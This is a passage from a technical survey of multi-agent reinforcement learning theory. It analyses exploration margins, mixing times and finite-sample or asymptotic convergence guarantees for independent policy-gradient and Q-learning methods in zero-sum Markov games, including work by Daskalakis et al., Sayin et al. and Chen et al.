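For this reason, results on learning from a single trajectory separate the mixing time from the smallest long-run frequency of any state-action pair. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names both as critical for the performance of Q-learning on such data and treats the smallest frequency as an information bottleneck. In the corridor, an action that a player takes 10% of the time in the last state occurs there about once in ten million steps. A small margin can lengthen the mixing time and lower the smallest frequency. It lowers the frequency in two ways, by making some states rare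 and by making some actions rare within those states.

### What a margin costs

Larger margins speed up mixing and make visits more frequent, but they also prevent the players from playing some equilibria. In the coin game, the equilibrium gives each side probability 1/2, so any margin below 1/2 still allows it. Many other games have equilibria that give some actions probability zero, and any positive margin rules these out. The simplest example is an action that is always worse than another, which a player with a margin must still sometimes take.

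Mixing an equilibrium with random play gives an upper bound on the loss caused by the margin. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and player 1 has $A_1$ actions. In each state, let player 1 follow its equilibrium policy with probability $1-A_1\delta_1$ and pick a uniformly random action with probability $A_1\delta_1$. Every action then has probability at least $\delta_1$, so the margin holds. In a matrix game, two payoffs differ by at most 2, so mixing lowers player 1's guaranteed payoff by at most $2A_1\delta_1$. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the Nash gap of the mixed pair is at most $2(A_1\delta_1+A_2\delta_2)$.

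In a Markov game the loss builds up over time. Let $D$ be the largest loss in value that player 1 suffers in any state, against an opponent who responds as well as possible. The random action costs at most $2A_1\delta_1/(1-\gamma)$ in the current state, since the payoffs in the local game now include discounted future values and lie between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Later losses add at most $\gamma D$. So

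$$D\le\frac{2A_1\delta_1}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\le\frac{2A_1\delta_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Adding player 2's loss, the class contains a pair, or comes arbitrarily close to one, whose Nash gap is at most $2(A_1\delta_1+A_2\delta_2)/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Even the best policy that respects the margin $\delta$ can lose value in proportion to $\delta$. Suppose a game has one state, and player 1 receives 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, whatever player 2 does. With $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the good action earns a discounted total of 10. A margin of 0.01 forces player 1 to take the bad action at least 1% of the time, which lowers that total by at least 0.1.

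The loss is larger when a mistake has lasting effects. Suppose the good action keeps play in a state that pays 1 per step, while the bad action moves it to a state that pays 0 and from which play almost never returns. The same margin of 0.01 reduces the value from 10 to about 9.17, a loss more than eight times as large as in the previous example. For small margins the loss is about $\gamma\delta_1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the square in the general bound is also necessary.

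To bring the Nash gap of the policies in play below $\varepsilon$ in such games, the margins must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the lemma's bound on the mixing time then grows like $\varepsilon^{-2r_b}$. This growth is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but the exponent depends on the game and can be large.

Softmax makes the trade-off much steeper, because its margin shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. Consider a matrix game with two actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a target gap of 0.1. Direct mixing with random play achieves the target with margins of 0.0125. The bound on softmax's bias is $2\tau\log2$, so meeting the target requires a temperature of about 0.072. If one action's estimated payoff is −1 and the other's is 1, softmax then plays the first with probability $1/(1+2^{40})$, about one in a trillion.

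In the game with two states that change by agreement, the slowest pair of policies with margins of 0.0125 mixes in about 2,200 steps. With margins of one in a trillion, it would take about $4\times10^{23}$ steps. These are worst cases, and a softmax learner whose estimates stay close together explores far more than its guaranteed minimum. Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute the exponential growth of their sample complexity to this weakness of softmax exploration.

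## Independent policy gradient in games that restart (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020)

Mixing times matter when two players learn from a single unbroken trajectory. If the game instead ends from time to time and restarts from a fixed distribution over states, the players return to those states however badly they explore. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich rely on such restarts in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2020) to prove what they believe is the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient learners in zero-sum Markov games.

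### Restarts in place of mixing

In this setting every joint action in every state ends the episode with positive probability, and $\zeta$ is the smallest of these probabilities. Each new episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution $\rho$. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the players sum them without discounting, since the chance of stopping acts as a discount factor. An episode lasts at most $1/\zeta$ steps on average.

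Joining the episodes end to end gives a Markov chain. From any state, the next state is a fresh draw from $\rho$ with probability at least $\zeta$, so $P_\pi(s,\cdot)\ge\zeta\rho$. This is the minorisation from the mixing argument, but it holds after one step and does not involve the exploration margin. With $\zeta=0.1$, the chain comes within 1/4 of its stationary distribution in at most 14 steps under every pair of policies, including deterministic ones.

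The start distribution also affects which states the players visit. In the four-state corridor, players who rarely chose "go" needed about a million steps to reach the last state. If episodes start in a uniformly random state, a quarter of them start in that last state. Restarts don't help if every episode starts in the first state, because they interrupt the few attempts that were succeeding.

The paper assumes that the game restarts, but many games don't. A player in an ongoing discounted game can reproduce the discounted total in expectation by no longer counting payoffs after a random time, but this does not return the state to $\rho$.

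### The update

Each player keeps a table with one probability distribution over actions per state. Call the tables $x$ for the player who will learn slowly and $y$ for the one who will learn fast. The slow player wants to minimise the expected total payoff $V(x,y)$ and the fast player wants to maximise it. Suppose for simplicity that both have $A$ actions. The slow player then plays

$$\pi_x(a\mid s)=(1-\xi_x)\,x_{s,a}+\frac{\xi_x}{A},$$

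an ε-greedy policy with exploration rate $\xi_x$, and the fast player does the same with $y$ and $\xi_y$. The margins are therefore $\xi_x/A$ and $\xi_y/A$.

After each episode, a player estimates how $V$ would change if it changed its table. The estimator is REINFORCE, a standard method from 1992 that needs only the player's own trajectory:

$$\widehat\nabla_x=\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T}r_t\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_x\log\pi_x(a_t\mid s_t).$$

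Each time the player takes action $a$ in state $s$, it adds the episode's total payoff times $(1-\xi_x)/\pi_x(a\mid s)$ to the entry for that pair in its gradient estimate. The slow player then updates its probability table by moving against its estimate with step size $\eta_x$, the fast player moves along its own with step size $\eta_y$, and each projects the result back onto the set of valid probability tables. On average, each estimate equals the true gradient.

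### How the margin limits the noise

The estimate divides by the probability of the action taken, so it is noisy for rare actions. In a game that always stops after one round, the entry for an action with payoff 1 and probability 0.01 has mean 1 and variance 99, up to the factor $1-\xi_x$. At probability 0.1 the variance is 9, and without a lower bound on the probability the variance is unbounded.

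Daskalakis and colleagues show that with the ε-greedy rule

$$\mathbb E\,\|\widehat\nabla_x-\nabla_xV\|^2\le\frac{24A^2}{\xi_x\,\zeta^4}.$$

The total payoff is at most the number of steps $T+1$ in absolute value, and squaring the sum of $T+1$ gradient terms contributes another factor of $T+1$. Each squared term contains $1/\pi_x^2$. Since the action occurs with probability $\pi_x$, taking the expectation cancels one power, and the margin bounds the remaining $1/\pi_x$ by $A/\xi_x$. Summing over actions gives a second factor of $A$. This leaves the fourth moment of the episode length, which is at most $24/\zeta^4$ whatever the players do.

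In terms of the margin $\delta=\xi_x/A$, the bound is $24A/(\delta\zeta^4)$. It grows like $1/\delta$ and does not involve the opponent's margin, whereas the bound on the mixing time grew like a power of $1/(\delta_1\delta_2)$ whose exponent depended on the game.

### The mismatch coefficient

Because $V$ is not convex in $x$, a player can stop improving at a bad policy even with exact gradients. The gradient entry for a state is proportional to how often play visits that state, so it is near zero in a state that play almost never reaches, even if the player behaves badly there.

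The start distribution limits this problem. Let $d^{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s)$ be the expected number of visits to $s$ in an episode, divided by the expected length of the episode. The minimax mismatch coefficient is

$$C_{\mathcal G}=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi^2}\min_{\pi^1}\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s)}{\rho(s)},\ \max_{\pi^1}\min_{\pi^2}\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s)}{\rho(s)}\Big\},$$

where each minimum runs only over best responses to the opponent's policy. The coefficient is large when a best response spends much of its time in states where episodes rarely start. A uniform start over $S$ states gives $C_{\mathcal G}\le S$.

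A player's loss compared with its best response is a sum over states: how often the best response visits the state, times how much the player's current choice there costs. The gradient contains the same costs, weighted by how often current play visits the state. Current play visits $s$ at least $\rho(s)$ times per episode on average, so the two weights differ by a factor of at most $C_{\mathcal G}/\zeta$. This yields the inequality that drives the proof, a gradient dominance condition:

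$$V(x,y)-\min_{x'}V(x',y)\le C_{\mathcal G}\Big(\frac1\zeta\max_{\bar x}\,\langle\nabla_xV(x,y),\,x-\bar x\rangle+\frac{2\xi_x}{\zeta^3}\Big).$$

If no direction offers the slow player a noticeable improvement, its policy is close to a best response, up to the bias from exploration. The same holds for the fast player.

Older conditions of this type, known as concentrability, bound the ratio for every pair of policies. Daskalakis and colleagues give a game with five states in which concentrability fails but the mismatch coefficient is finite. The joint action in the first state determines which of the other four comes next, and one of these is reached only if both players choose their worse action. If episodes never start in that state, the ratio is infinite for the pair of policies that leads there. The mismatch coefficient excludes this pair because it considers only pairs in which at least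 one player responds optimally, and that player never chooses the worse action.

The coefficient can still be infinite in simple games. Suppose every episode of the corridor begins in the first state and player 1 is rewarded only in the last. If the opponent always chooses "go", player 1's best response is also to choose "go", which takes play to states with $\rho(s)=0$, so the theorem gives no bound. Algorithms that seek out rarely visited states can avoid this dependence. Nash V-learning, from the same year, does so for independent learners, but it outputs policies that depend on more than the current state. Daskalakis and colleagues accept the coefficient because they want to analyse the methods that practitioners use.

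### The theorem

For a target accuracy $\varepsilon$, the players choose

$$\eta_x\propto\varepsilon^{10.5},\qquad \eta_y\propto\varepsilon^{6},\qquad \xi_x\propto\varepsilon,\qquad \xi_y\propto\varepsilon^{2}.$$

After $N$ episodes, the tables $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ that the slow player has used satisfy

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\pi}V(x^{(i)},\pi)\Big]-V_*\le\varepsilon,\qquad N=O\!\left(\frac{A^{10.75}\,S^{1.25}\,C_{\mathcal G}^{17.5}}{\varepsilon^{12.5}\,\zeta^{48.5}}\right),$$

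where $V_*$ is the equilibrium value and $\pi$ ranges over all policies of the opponent. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's, before one counts the constants.

The players learn at different speeds because the slow player is in effect minimising $\Phi(x)=\max_yV(x,y)$, the payoff against the worst opponent. If the fast player always played a best response, the slow player's gradient would point downhill on $\Phi$, and about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps would be enough. The fast player has to learn its response, but the proof shows that it stays close to a best response if $x$ moves slowly enough. This raises the number of steps to $\varepsilon^{-10}$ for gradients with constant noise.

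Exploration accounts for the rest of the exponent. The bias from the fast player's exploration enters the final error under a square root, so $\xi_y$ has to shrink like $\varepsilon^2$. The fast player's noise then grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and the slow player's like $\varepsilon^{-1}$, by the variance bound. Smaller steps compensate for both but increase the number of iterations by another factor of $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$.

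These exponents are far too large for the bound to predict running times. Halving the target multiplies $N$ by about 5,800, and $\zeta=0.1$ alone contributes a factor of about $3\times10^{48}$. Daskalakis and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the exponents. Their contribution is a bound with polynomial dependence on every parameter, including the margin. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, say that the 2020 paper derives no explicit rate, but the full version of the theorem in its appendix contains the rate above.

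### What converges, and for whom

The theorem bounds the average error of the slow player's policies, but not the error of the last one. An iterate picked uniformly at random has expected error at most $\varepsilon$, so its error exceeds $10\varepsilon$ with probability at most 1/10. *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as last-iterate convergence, which is stronger than what the theorem states. The step sizes are fixed in advance for one $\varepsilon$, so a longer run with the same step sizes need not reduce the error.

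Averaging the errors is different from averaging the policies. In a matrix game, the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so the average strategy inherits good properties from the sequence. This fails when there are several states. Suppose a player earns 1 only by choosing "go" in two consecutive states. A policy that chooses "go" in only one of the two states earns 0. The average of the two such policies chooses "go" with probability 1/2 in each state and earns 1/4.

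The guarantee also covers only one of the two parts of the Nash gap, the amount an opponent could gain against the slow player. As *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains, the fast learner only approximates a best response to the slow one. In the coin game, suppose player 2 is the slow player and shows heads 51% of the time. Player 1 can gain only 0.01 per visit to Play from this, and does so by always showing heads. But an opponent could then switch to tails and cut player 1's payoff from 0.51 to 0. Daskalakis and colleagues remark that a second run with the roles exchanged finds a good policy for the other player too, which doubles the total training.

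Later papers strengthened the guarantee while keeping the unequal step sizes. Zeng and colleagues add an entropy bonus that shrinks over time and prove that the error of the last iterate falls like $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ updates. They assume exact gradients, a start distribution that gives every state positive probability, and a single positive lower bound on every action's probability across the equilibria of all the games with an entropy bonus. The margin therefore comes from the equilibria instead of forced exploration. In their simulation of a two-state game, plain gradient steps kept oscillating, although the average of the policies converged.

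Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, study a wider class of games where payoffs can depend nonlinearly on how often play visits each state and action. They keep the ε-greedy policies and the full-support start distribution, and add a small penalty term to the objective. Their alternating method finds an approximate equilibrium for both players in $O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ iterations. Each iteration uses a batch of episodes, so this count is not directly comparable to $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$.

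### Are unequal learning rates a form of coordination?

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats unequal step sizes as implicit coordination, as do Chen and colleagues. By contrast, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) classifies the 2020 method as both uncoupled and rational.

Daskalakis and colleagues concede part of the objection. Their definition of independence requires that each player learn about the game only through its own trajectories and store only a constant number of trajectories and parameter vectors. The storage limit is meant to stop players from using their moves to reconstruct the whole game in memory and then solving it privately. Their method meets both conditions, but the players must agree beforehand on which of them learns slowly, which they call "a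 very small amount of a-priori coordination". They reserve the term *strong independence* for methods in which the players do not agree on different roles, whether through step sizes or exploration rates, and state that theirs does not qualify.

The players agree once, before play, and exchange nothing afterwards. The agreement involves more than choosing roles, because the step sizes in the theorem also depend on $\varepsilon$, $\zeta$, $C_{\mathcal G}$, the number of states and the larger of the two action counts. A player with payoff-based feedback is not sure to know any of these. If two agents from different designers both picked the slow setting, their rates would be equal and the theorem would not apply.

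When both players use the same learning rate, their gradient steps can cycle at a constant distance from equilibrium even in matrix games, and *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) notes that the policies can diverge. Condon (1990) found the same pattern in games where only one player moves in each state. Learning can cycle if both players improve their policies step by step, or if both jump to best responses, but it converges if one player improves step by step and the other jumps to best responses.

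Daskalakis and colleagues call the two-timescale rule necessary. It is necessary for plain gradient steps but not for independent learning in general, since symmetric methods followed within a year. They had already tried one symmetric method, extragradient, in which each player takes a trial step and then updates from its original position using the gradient at the trial point. They tested it on the ratio game, which has a single state and the value $V(x,y)=x^\top Ry\,/\,x^\top My$, where $R$ holds the payoffs and $M$ the stopping probabilities.

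The usual proofs of last-iterate convergence assume the Minty variational inequality, roughly that a step along the gradients never leads away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues found a ratio game with two actions per player that violates this condition, yet the extragradient method with equal rates still reached the equilibrium. It converged more slowly, and with oscillations, in a randomly generated game that violates the condition arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The method also converged in random games with several states. Daskalakis and colleagues posed the proof of convergence for the ratio game as an open problem.

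## Decentralized Q-learning with a falling temperature (Sayin and co-authors, 2021)

Daskalakis and colleagues needed one player to learn slowly while the other learned fast. Sayin and colleagues instead have each player update its estimates of its actions' values quickly and its estimates of the states' values slowly. Both players follow the same rule and learn from a single trajectory without restarts. Their value estimates converge, but the proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

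### Two estimates at two speeds

Player $i$ keeps a local Q-function $q^i(s,a)$, its estimate of what action $a$ is worth in state $s$ given how the opponent currently behaves, and a value estimate $v^i(s)$. It also counts its visits to each state. On the $c$-th visit to $s$ it draws an action $a$ from the softmax policy $\pi^i(\cdot\mid s)=\sigma_{\tau_c}(q^i(s,\cdot))$, receives $r^i$ and sees the next state $s'$. It then updates

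$$q^i(s,a)\leftarrow q^i(s,a)+\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha_c}{\pi^i(a\mid s)}\Big\}\big(r^i+\gamma v^i(s')-q^i(s,a)\big),$$

$$v^i(s)\leftarrow v^i(s)+\beta_c\Big(\sum_{a'}\pi^i(a'\mid s)\,q^i(s,a')-v^i(s)\Big),$$

with the old estimates on the right-hand sides. All other entries stay as they are. Typical step sizes are $\alpha_c=c^{-\rho_\alpha}$ and $\beta_c=c^{-\rho_\beta}$ with $1/2<\rho_\alpha<\rho_\beta\le 1$, so $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ tends to zero.

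Dividing by $\pi^i(a\mid s)$ makes all entries move at rate $\alpha_c$ on average. This division comes from individual Q-learning, which Leslie and Collins proposed in 2005 for repeated matrix games. Without it, the estimates of rare actions could change more slowly than the value estimates, which are supposed to be slower.

The cap at 1 keeps the estimates bounded. If payoffs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the value of any policy lies within $[-D,D]$, where $D=R/(1-\gamma)$. Estimates that start in this range stay there because the cap makes each update a weighted average of two numbers in the range. The players need to know $R$, but their schedules do not depend on the number of states or on a target accuracy.

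### When the temperature may fall to zero

The theorem has two cases, one for the weak and one for the strong reachability condition that Ozdaglar and colleagues list. The temperature must stay above a positive floor $\tau_\infty$ under the weak condition, but may fall to zero under the strong one.

The bounds for a positive floor contain an auxiliary constant from the proof, and the table gives the smallest value of each bound. Here $\xi$ is the logarithm of the largest number of joint actions in any state.

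| Reachability | Temperature | Error of the value estimates | Nash gap of the averaged policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some joint actions lead from any state to any other | Falls to $\tau_\infty>0$ | At most $\tau_\infty\,\xi\,\dfrac{3-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | At most $\tau_\infty\,\xi\,\dfrac{4(1+2\gamma-\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$ |
| Play reaches every state whatever the players do | Falls to 0 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |

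These limits hold with probability one. The coin game allows a temperature of zero because it switches state at every step, even though its chain never mixes. The corridor and the two-state game whose state changes by agreement require a temperature floor above zero, since players who always choose "stop" or "stay" never leave their state.

Sayin and colleagues state the stronger condition for "any infinite sequence of actions", but their proof needs something stricter. Suppose play moves from a home state to Left or Right with equal probability. Player 1 gets back home from Left only with action $x$ and from Right only with action $y$, and any other choice leads to a fourth state, which returns home. A player who sees the current state can avoid the fourth state forever, although no list of actions fixed in advance is sure to avoid it. Softmax policies depend on the state, so the proof needs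 a probability of at least $p$ of visiting each state within $n$ steps, however the players react to what they see. The uniform hitting time $L$ is then at most $n/p$.

The policies in the table are weighted averages of each player's past softmax policies, with more weight on recent ones. The theorem does not cover the players' current policies, which can differ a lot from these averages at low temperatures because softmax turns small differences between estimates into nearly deterministic choices. If a player's estimates for heads and tails differ by 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 the player chooses the side with the higher estimate more than 99.99% of the time, even though the equilibrium probability is 1/2.

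The rule is also rational in the sense of Bowling and Veloso. If the opponent's policy converges to a stationary one that gives every action positive probability, the learner's value estimates converge to the best-response values, up to an error proportional to the temperature floor. The proof treats the opponent's actions as random events in the environment and applies the theorem to a game against a dummy player with one action.

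### How fast the temperature may fall

If the temperature falls too quickly, a player may never correct a wrong estimate. Suppose $\tau_c=\kappa/\log c$ and a player's estimate for one of its two actions stays $\Delta$ below its estimate for the other. On the $c$-th visit, it takes the lower-estimated action with probability about $c^{-\Delta/\kappa}$. The sum of these probabilities over all visits is infinite if $\Delta\le\kappa$ and finite if $\Delta>\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$ and $\Delta=2$, the chance that the player ever tries the action again after its hundredth visit is about 1%, so an estimate that is too low by then will probably stay too low.

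Trying every action infinitely often is not enough, because rare actions also cause large updates. Two estimates in $[-D,D]$ differ by at most $2D$, so with $A$ actions softmax gives each a probability of at least $e^{-2D/\tau_c}/A$. The squared step sizes are then at most $A^2\alpha_c^2e^{4D/\tau_c}$, and the proof needs their sum to be finite so that the noise averages out. Sayin and colleagues therefore require $\alpha_c^{\rho}\,e^{4D/\tau_c}$ to stay bounded for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for which $\sum_c\alpha_c^{2-\rho}$ is finite. The schedule

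$$\tau_c=\frac{\bar\tau}{1+\bar\tau\,\dfrac{\rho_\alpha\rho}{4D}\log c}$$

satisfies this for any starting temperature $\bar\tau>0$ and any $\rho<2-1/\rho_\alpha$. The temperature falls like $1/\log c$, and the guaranteed margin shrinks like $c^{-\rho_\alpha\rho/2}$, which is slower than $c^{-1/2}$. The requirement is stricter than the noise demands, since the variance of an update is of order $\alpha_c^2/\pi^i(a\mid s)$ and the proof bounds it by $\alpha_c^2/\pi^i(a\mid s)^2$.

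This schedule would still cause trouble in games where the players control which states they visit. In the corridor, suppose both players choose "go" with probability $c^{-0.3}$ on their $c$-th visit to a state, which is close to the guaranteed margin for the step sizes in the paper's simulations. They then advance with probability $c^{-0.6}$. By the time the first state has had $N$ visits, the second has had on the order of $N^{0.4}$, the third $N^{0.16}$ and the last $N^{0.06}$. Every state keeps recurring, but the later ones get a shrinking share of the visits.

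Such imbalances undo the separation of speeds, because the step sizes depend on visit counts. With $\alpha_c=c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_c=1/c$, a state with a million visits updates its local Q-function with $\alpha\approx 4\times10^{-6}$, while a neighbouring state with 10,000 visits updates its value with $\beta=10^{-4}$, 25 times as large. The local game at the first state would then change faster than the players there can learn it. The proof therefore requires that players visit the states at comparable frequencies. A positive temperature floor ensures this in games with the weaker kind of reachability, because it keeps every action probability above a fixed margin.

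### Value estimates that do not cancel

Because each player computes its own value estimates, $v^1$ and $v^2$ need not sum to zero. Let $Q^i(a,b)$ be player $i$'s payoff matrix in the local game at a given state, that is, its immediate payoff plus the discounted average of $v^i$ over the next state. The immediate payoffs cancel, so

$$Q^1(a,b)+Q^2(a,b)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\big(v^1(s')+v^2(s')\big).$$

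The local game is as far from zero-sum as the value estimates are from cancelling, times $\gamma$.

Because the players do not see each other's actions, their payoff estimates can also be inconsistent with anything the opponent could do. In the coin-matching game, for example, player 1's expected payoffs for heads and tails always sum to 1, so initial estimates of 1 for both cannot be correct for any strategy of player 2.

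The proof handles both problems with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until it reaches zero. Since the value estimates move slowly, the proof first treats them, and hence $Q^1$ and $Q^2$, as fixed. Let $H$ be the entropy and $\hat\pi^j$ the running average of the opponent's softmax policies. The function is

$$\Big[\sum_{i}\max_{\mu}\{\mu\cdot q^i+\tau H(\mu)\}-\lambda\zeta\Big]_+ +\sum_i\|q^i-Q^i\hat\pi^{j}\|^2,$$

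where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ is a constant between 1 and $1/\gamma$, and

$$\zeta=\max_{a,b}|Q^1(a,b)+Q^2(a,b)|+\tau\log(A_1A_2).$$

The last sum measures how far the estimates $q^i$ are from $Q^i\hat\pi^j$, the payoffs that the opponent's average policy would produce. Both move towards the payoffs against the opponent's current softmax policy, so the difference between them decays exponentially.

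Write $m$ for the sum of the two maxima inside the bracket. If the local game were exactly zero-sum and there were no smoothing, $m$ would end up as the Nash gap of the averaged policies in that game and would fall to zero. In general, differentiating along the trajectory gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\le -m+\zeta .$$

So $m$ falls whenever it exceeds $\zeta$, and since $\lambda>1$ it drops below $\lambda\zeta$ and stays there. It need not go to zero, because the players' payoffs may have a nonzero sum when the game is not zero-sum. The truncation keeps the function constant when $m$ is below $\lambda\zeta$, where $m$ need not keep falling.

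The proof then lets the value estimates move. Each player's value estimate follows its expected payoff in the local game, and the bound on $m$, with a matching lower bound, shows that these two payoffs eventually sum to at most

$$\lambda\gamma\max_{s'}|v^1(s')+v^2(s')|+\lambda\tau\,\xi$$

in absolute value. Since $\lambda<1/\gamma$, the factor $\lambda\gamma$ is below 1 and the mismatch shrinks. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1.05$ the factor is 0.945. In the limit the mismatch is at most $\lambda\xi\tau_\infty/(1-\lambda\gamma)$, which is zero if the temperature falls to zero. The local games become zero-sum, each player's expected payoff approaches the minimax value, and the slow updates turn into a noisy version of Shapley's iteration.

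### Why the proof gives no rate

Ozdaglar (2023), in *Independent Learning Dynamics for Stochastic Games*, describes this result and her earlier ones on fictitious play as "all asymptotic". Several steps of the full proof, in *Supplementary Materials for “Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games”*, don't bound how long convergence takes. The proof replaces the random updates with a differential equation, using a theorem about the iterates' limiting behavior, not their speed. It shows that the errors from other states' changing values eventually vanish, but not when. The last step repeatedly shrinks an upper bound on the errors, but each reduction holds only after some unspecified finite time.

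Even if these steps were quantified, the cooling schedule would make convergence slow. Lowering the temperature to $\tau$ takes roughly $\exp\!\big(4D/(\rho_\alpha\rho\,\tau)\big)$ visits to each state, so after $c$ visits the bound on the smoothing error has fallen only like $1/\log c$. Chen and colleagues later gave a finite-sample analysis of the non-zero-sum error for a related method with a fixed temperature.

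Random exploration at a fixed rate avoids the exponentially small margin. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, keep the normalised update but add a separate policy that moves gradually towards the action that looks best, mixed with uniform play at rate $\epsilon$. Their guarantee covers the policies the players use, not just averages of them. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating in the limit.

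With $\gamma=0.9$ and two actions per player, holding that gain to 0.1 takes $\epsilon=0.0005$, a margin of 0.00025. For the same target, the 2021 bound needs a temperature floor of about $9\times10^{-6}$, which guarantees a margin of around $10^{-960{,}000}$. But the newer method's proof assumes that every joint action leads to every state with positive probability in one step, which is not true even in the coin game, and it gives no convergence rate either.

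### The simulations

Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with five states, three actions per player and $\gamma=0.6$, averaging over 20 runs. They drew the payoffs at random, multiplied those in state $s$ by $e^{s^2}$ and rescaled them to lie between −1 and 1. They also drew two sets of transition probabilities at random, one for each reachability condition. In both cases, the value estimates approached the equilibrium values, and the spread of the estimates across runs narrowed.

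The scaling makes this an easier test than the number of states suggests. Payoffs in state 5 are typically about 8,000 times as large as those in state 4 and billions of times as large as those in state 1, so almost all of the conflict is in state 5.

In the case where the temperature should fall to zero, the paper's constants only lower it from 0.07 to 0.066 over a million visits to a state. Halving it would take about $10^{98}$ visits. In the other case, the temperature starts at 45,000, falls towards a floor of 0.0002, and is 0.045 after a million visits. Sayin and colleagues say they chose the starting temperatures "to generate aesthetic plots". The two learning speeds are also close together, since the step size $\beta_c$ is still a quarter of $\alpha_c$ after a million visits.

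A larger experiment used 20 states, ten actions per player and $\gamma=0.5$, with one example run shown for each condition. In both runs, the temperature started at 0.1 and followed the same logarithmic schedule, but one run had a floor of 0.02. That floor would take effect only after about $10^{363}$ visits, so the runs had identical temperatures and differed only in their transitions. The value estimates again settled near equilibrium, and the two players' estimates summed to nearly zero. The plots therefore support convergence at a nearly constant temperature, but they do not test the zero-temperature limit or measure the Nash gap of the policies.

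## Smoothed best response with value iteration (Chen and co-authors, 2023)

Sayin and colleagues prove that their learners' value estimates converge, but not how fast. Chen and colleagues obtain a finite-sample bound for a closely related method, which they call value iteration with smoothed best response. Their players hold the value estimates fixed for a long stretch of play while they learn the local games, then update all the values at once instead of changing them slowly. The temperature stays fixed throughout. Both players follow the same rule with the same step sizes and learn from a single trajectory. The only assumption about state visits is that at least one pair of policies induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain.

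### The rule for a single state

In a matrix game, each player $i$ keeps two lists with one entry per action. The list $\pi^i$ is the policy the player uses, and $q^i$ contains its estimates of each action's payoff against the opponent's current policy. The policy starts uniform and the estimates start at zero. In round $k$, the player does the following.

1. It moves its policy a small step towards the softmax response to its estimates: $\pi^i_{k+1}=\pi^i_k+\beta\,(\sigma_\tau(q^i_k)-\pi^i_k)$.
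2. It draws an action $a$ from $\pi^i_{k+1}$, plays it and receives a payoff $r$.
3. It updates the estimate for that action only: $q^i_{k+1}(a)=q^i_k(a)+\alpha\,(r-q^i_k(a))$.

In the coin-matching game with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.5$, if player 1 shows heads in the first round and wins 1, its estimate for heads rises to 0.5, and softmax gives heads a probability of 0.73. Under the rule of Sayin and colleagues, the player would use that probability in the next round. Here, the player's probability of heads moves only 1% of the way there, from 0.5 to 0.502.

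The policies change much more slowly than the payoff estimates so that the estimates stay accurate. Each estimate would settle around the true average payoff of its action if the opponent's policy were fixed, and it still tracks that payoff with a small lag when the policy changes slowly. Unlike Sayin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues do not divide the update by the probability of the action, so estimates of rare actions change slowly and the policies have to change even more slowly.

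Leslie and Collins proposed this rule in 2003 and proved that it converges when $\beta/\alpha$ shrinks to zero, but gave no rate. Chen and colleagues keep the ratio $c=\beta/\alpha$ constant, because a ratio that shrinks to zero usually slows convergence. In their March 2023 preprint, they presented the rule as new and called it "doubly smoothed", since the small policy step and the softmax are two separate kinds of smoothing. They credit Leslie and Collins in the NeurIPS version.

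The rule's natural resting point is the Nash distribution, and the entropy-regularised Nash gap measures the distance from it. For payoff matrices $R_1$ and $R_2$, entropy $H$ and opponent $j$, this gap is

$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\sum_{i=1,2}\max_{\mu}\big\{(\mu-\pi^i)^\top R_i\,\pi^{j}+\tau H(\mu)-\tau H(\pi^i)\big\}.$$

This is zero only at the Nash distribution, and the ordinary Nash gap exceeds it by at most $2\tau\log A$, where $A$ is the larger of the two action counts. After $K$ rounds with constant step sizes, its expected value is at most

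$$B\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{4}\Big)^{K}+8\Lambda\beta+\frac{64\,\alpha}{c},$$

where $B$ and $\Lambda$ depend only on the temperature and the number of actions. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the other two come from the size of the steps. If the steps shrink like $1/k$ instead, the whole bound falls like $1/K$, so a regularised gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

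That is faster than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ that payoff-based learners need in general smooth, strongly monotone games. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of matrix games. A player's payoff is linear in its own policy, so the gradient is the vector of its actions' expected payoffs, which $q^i$ estimates directly.

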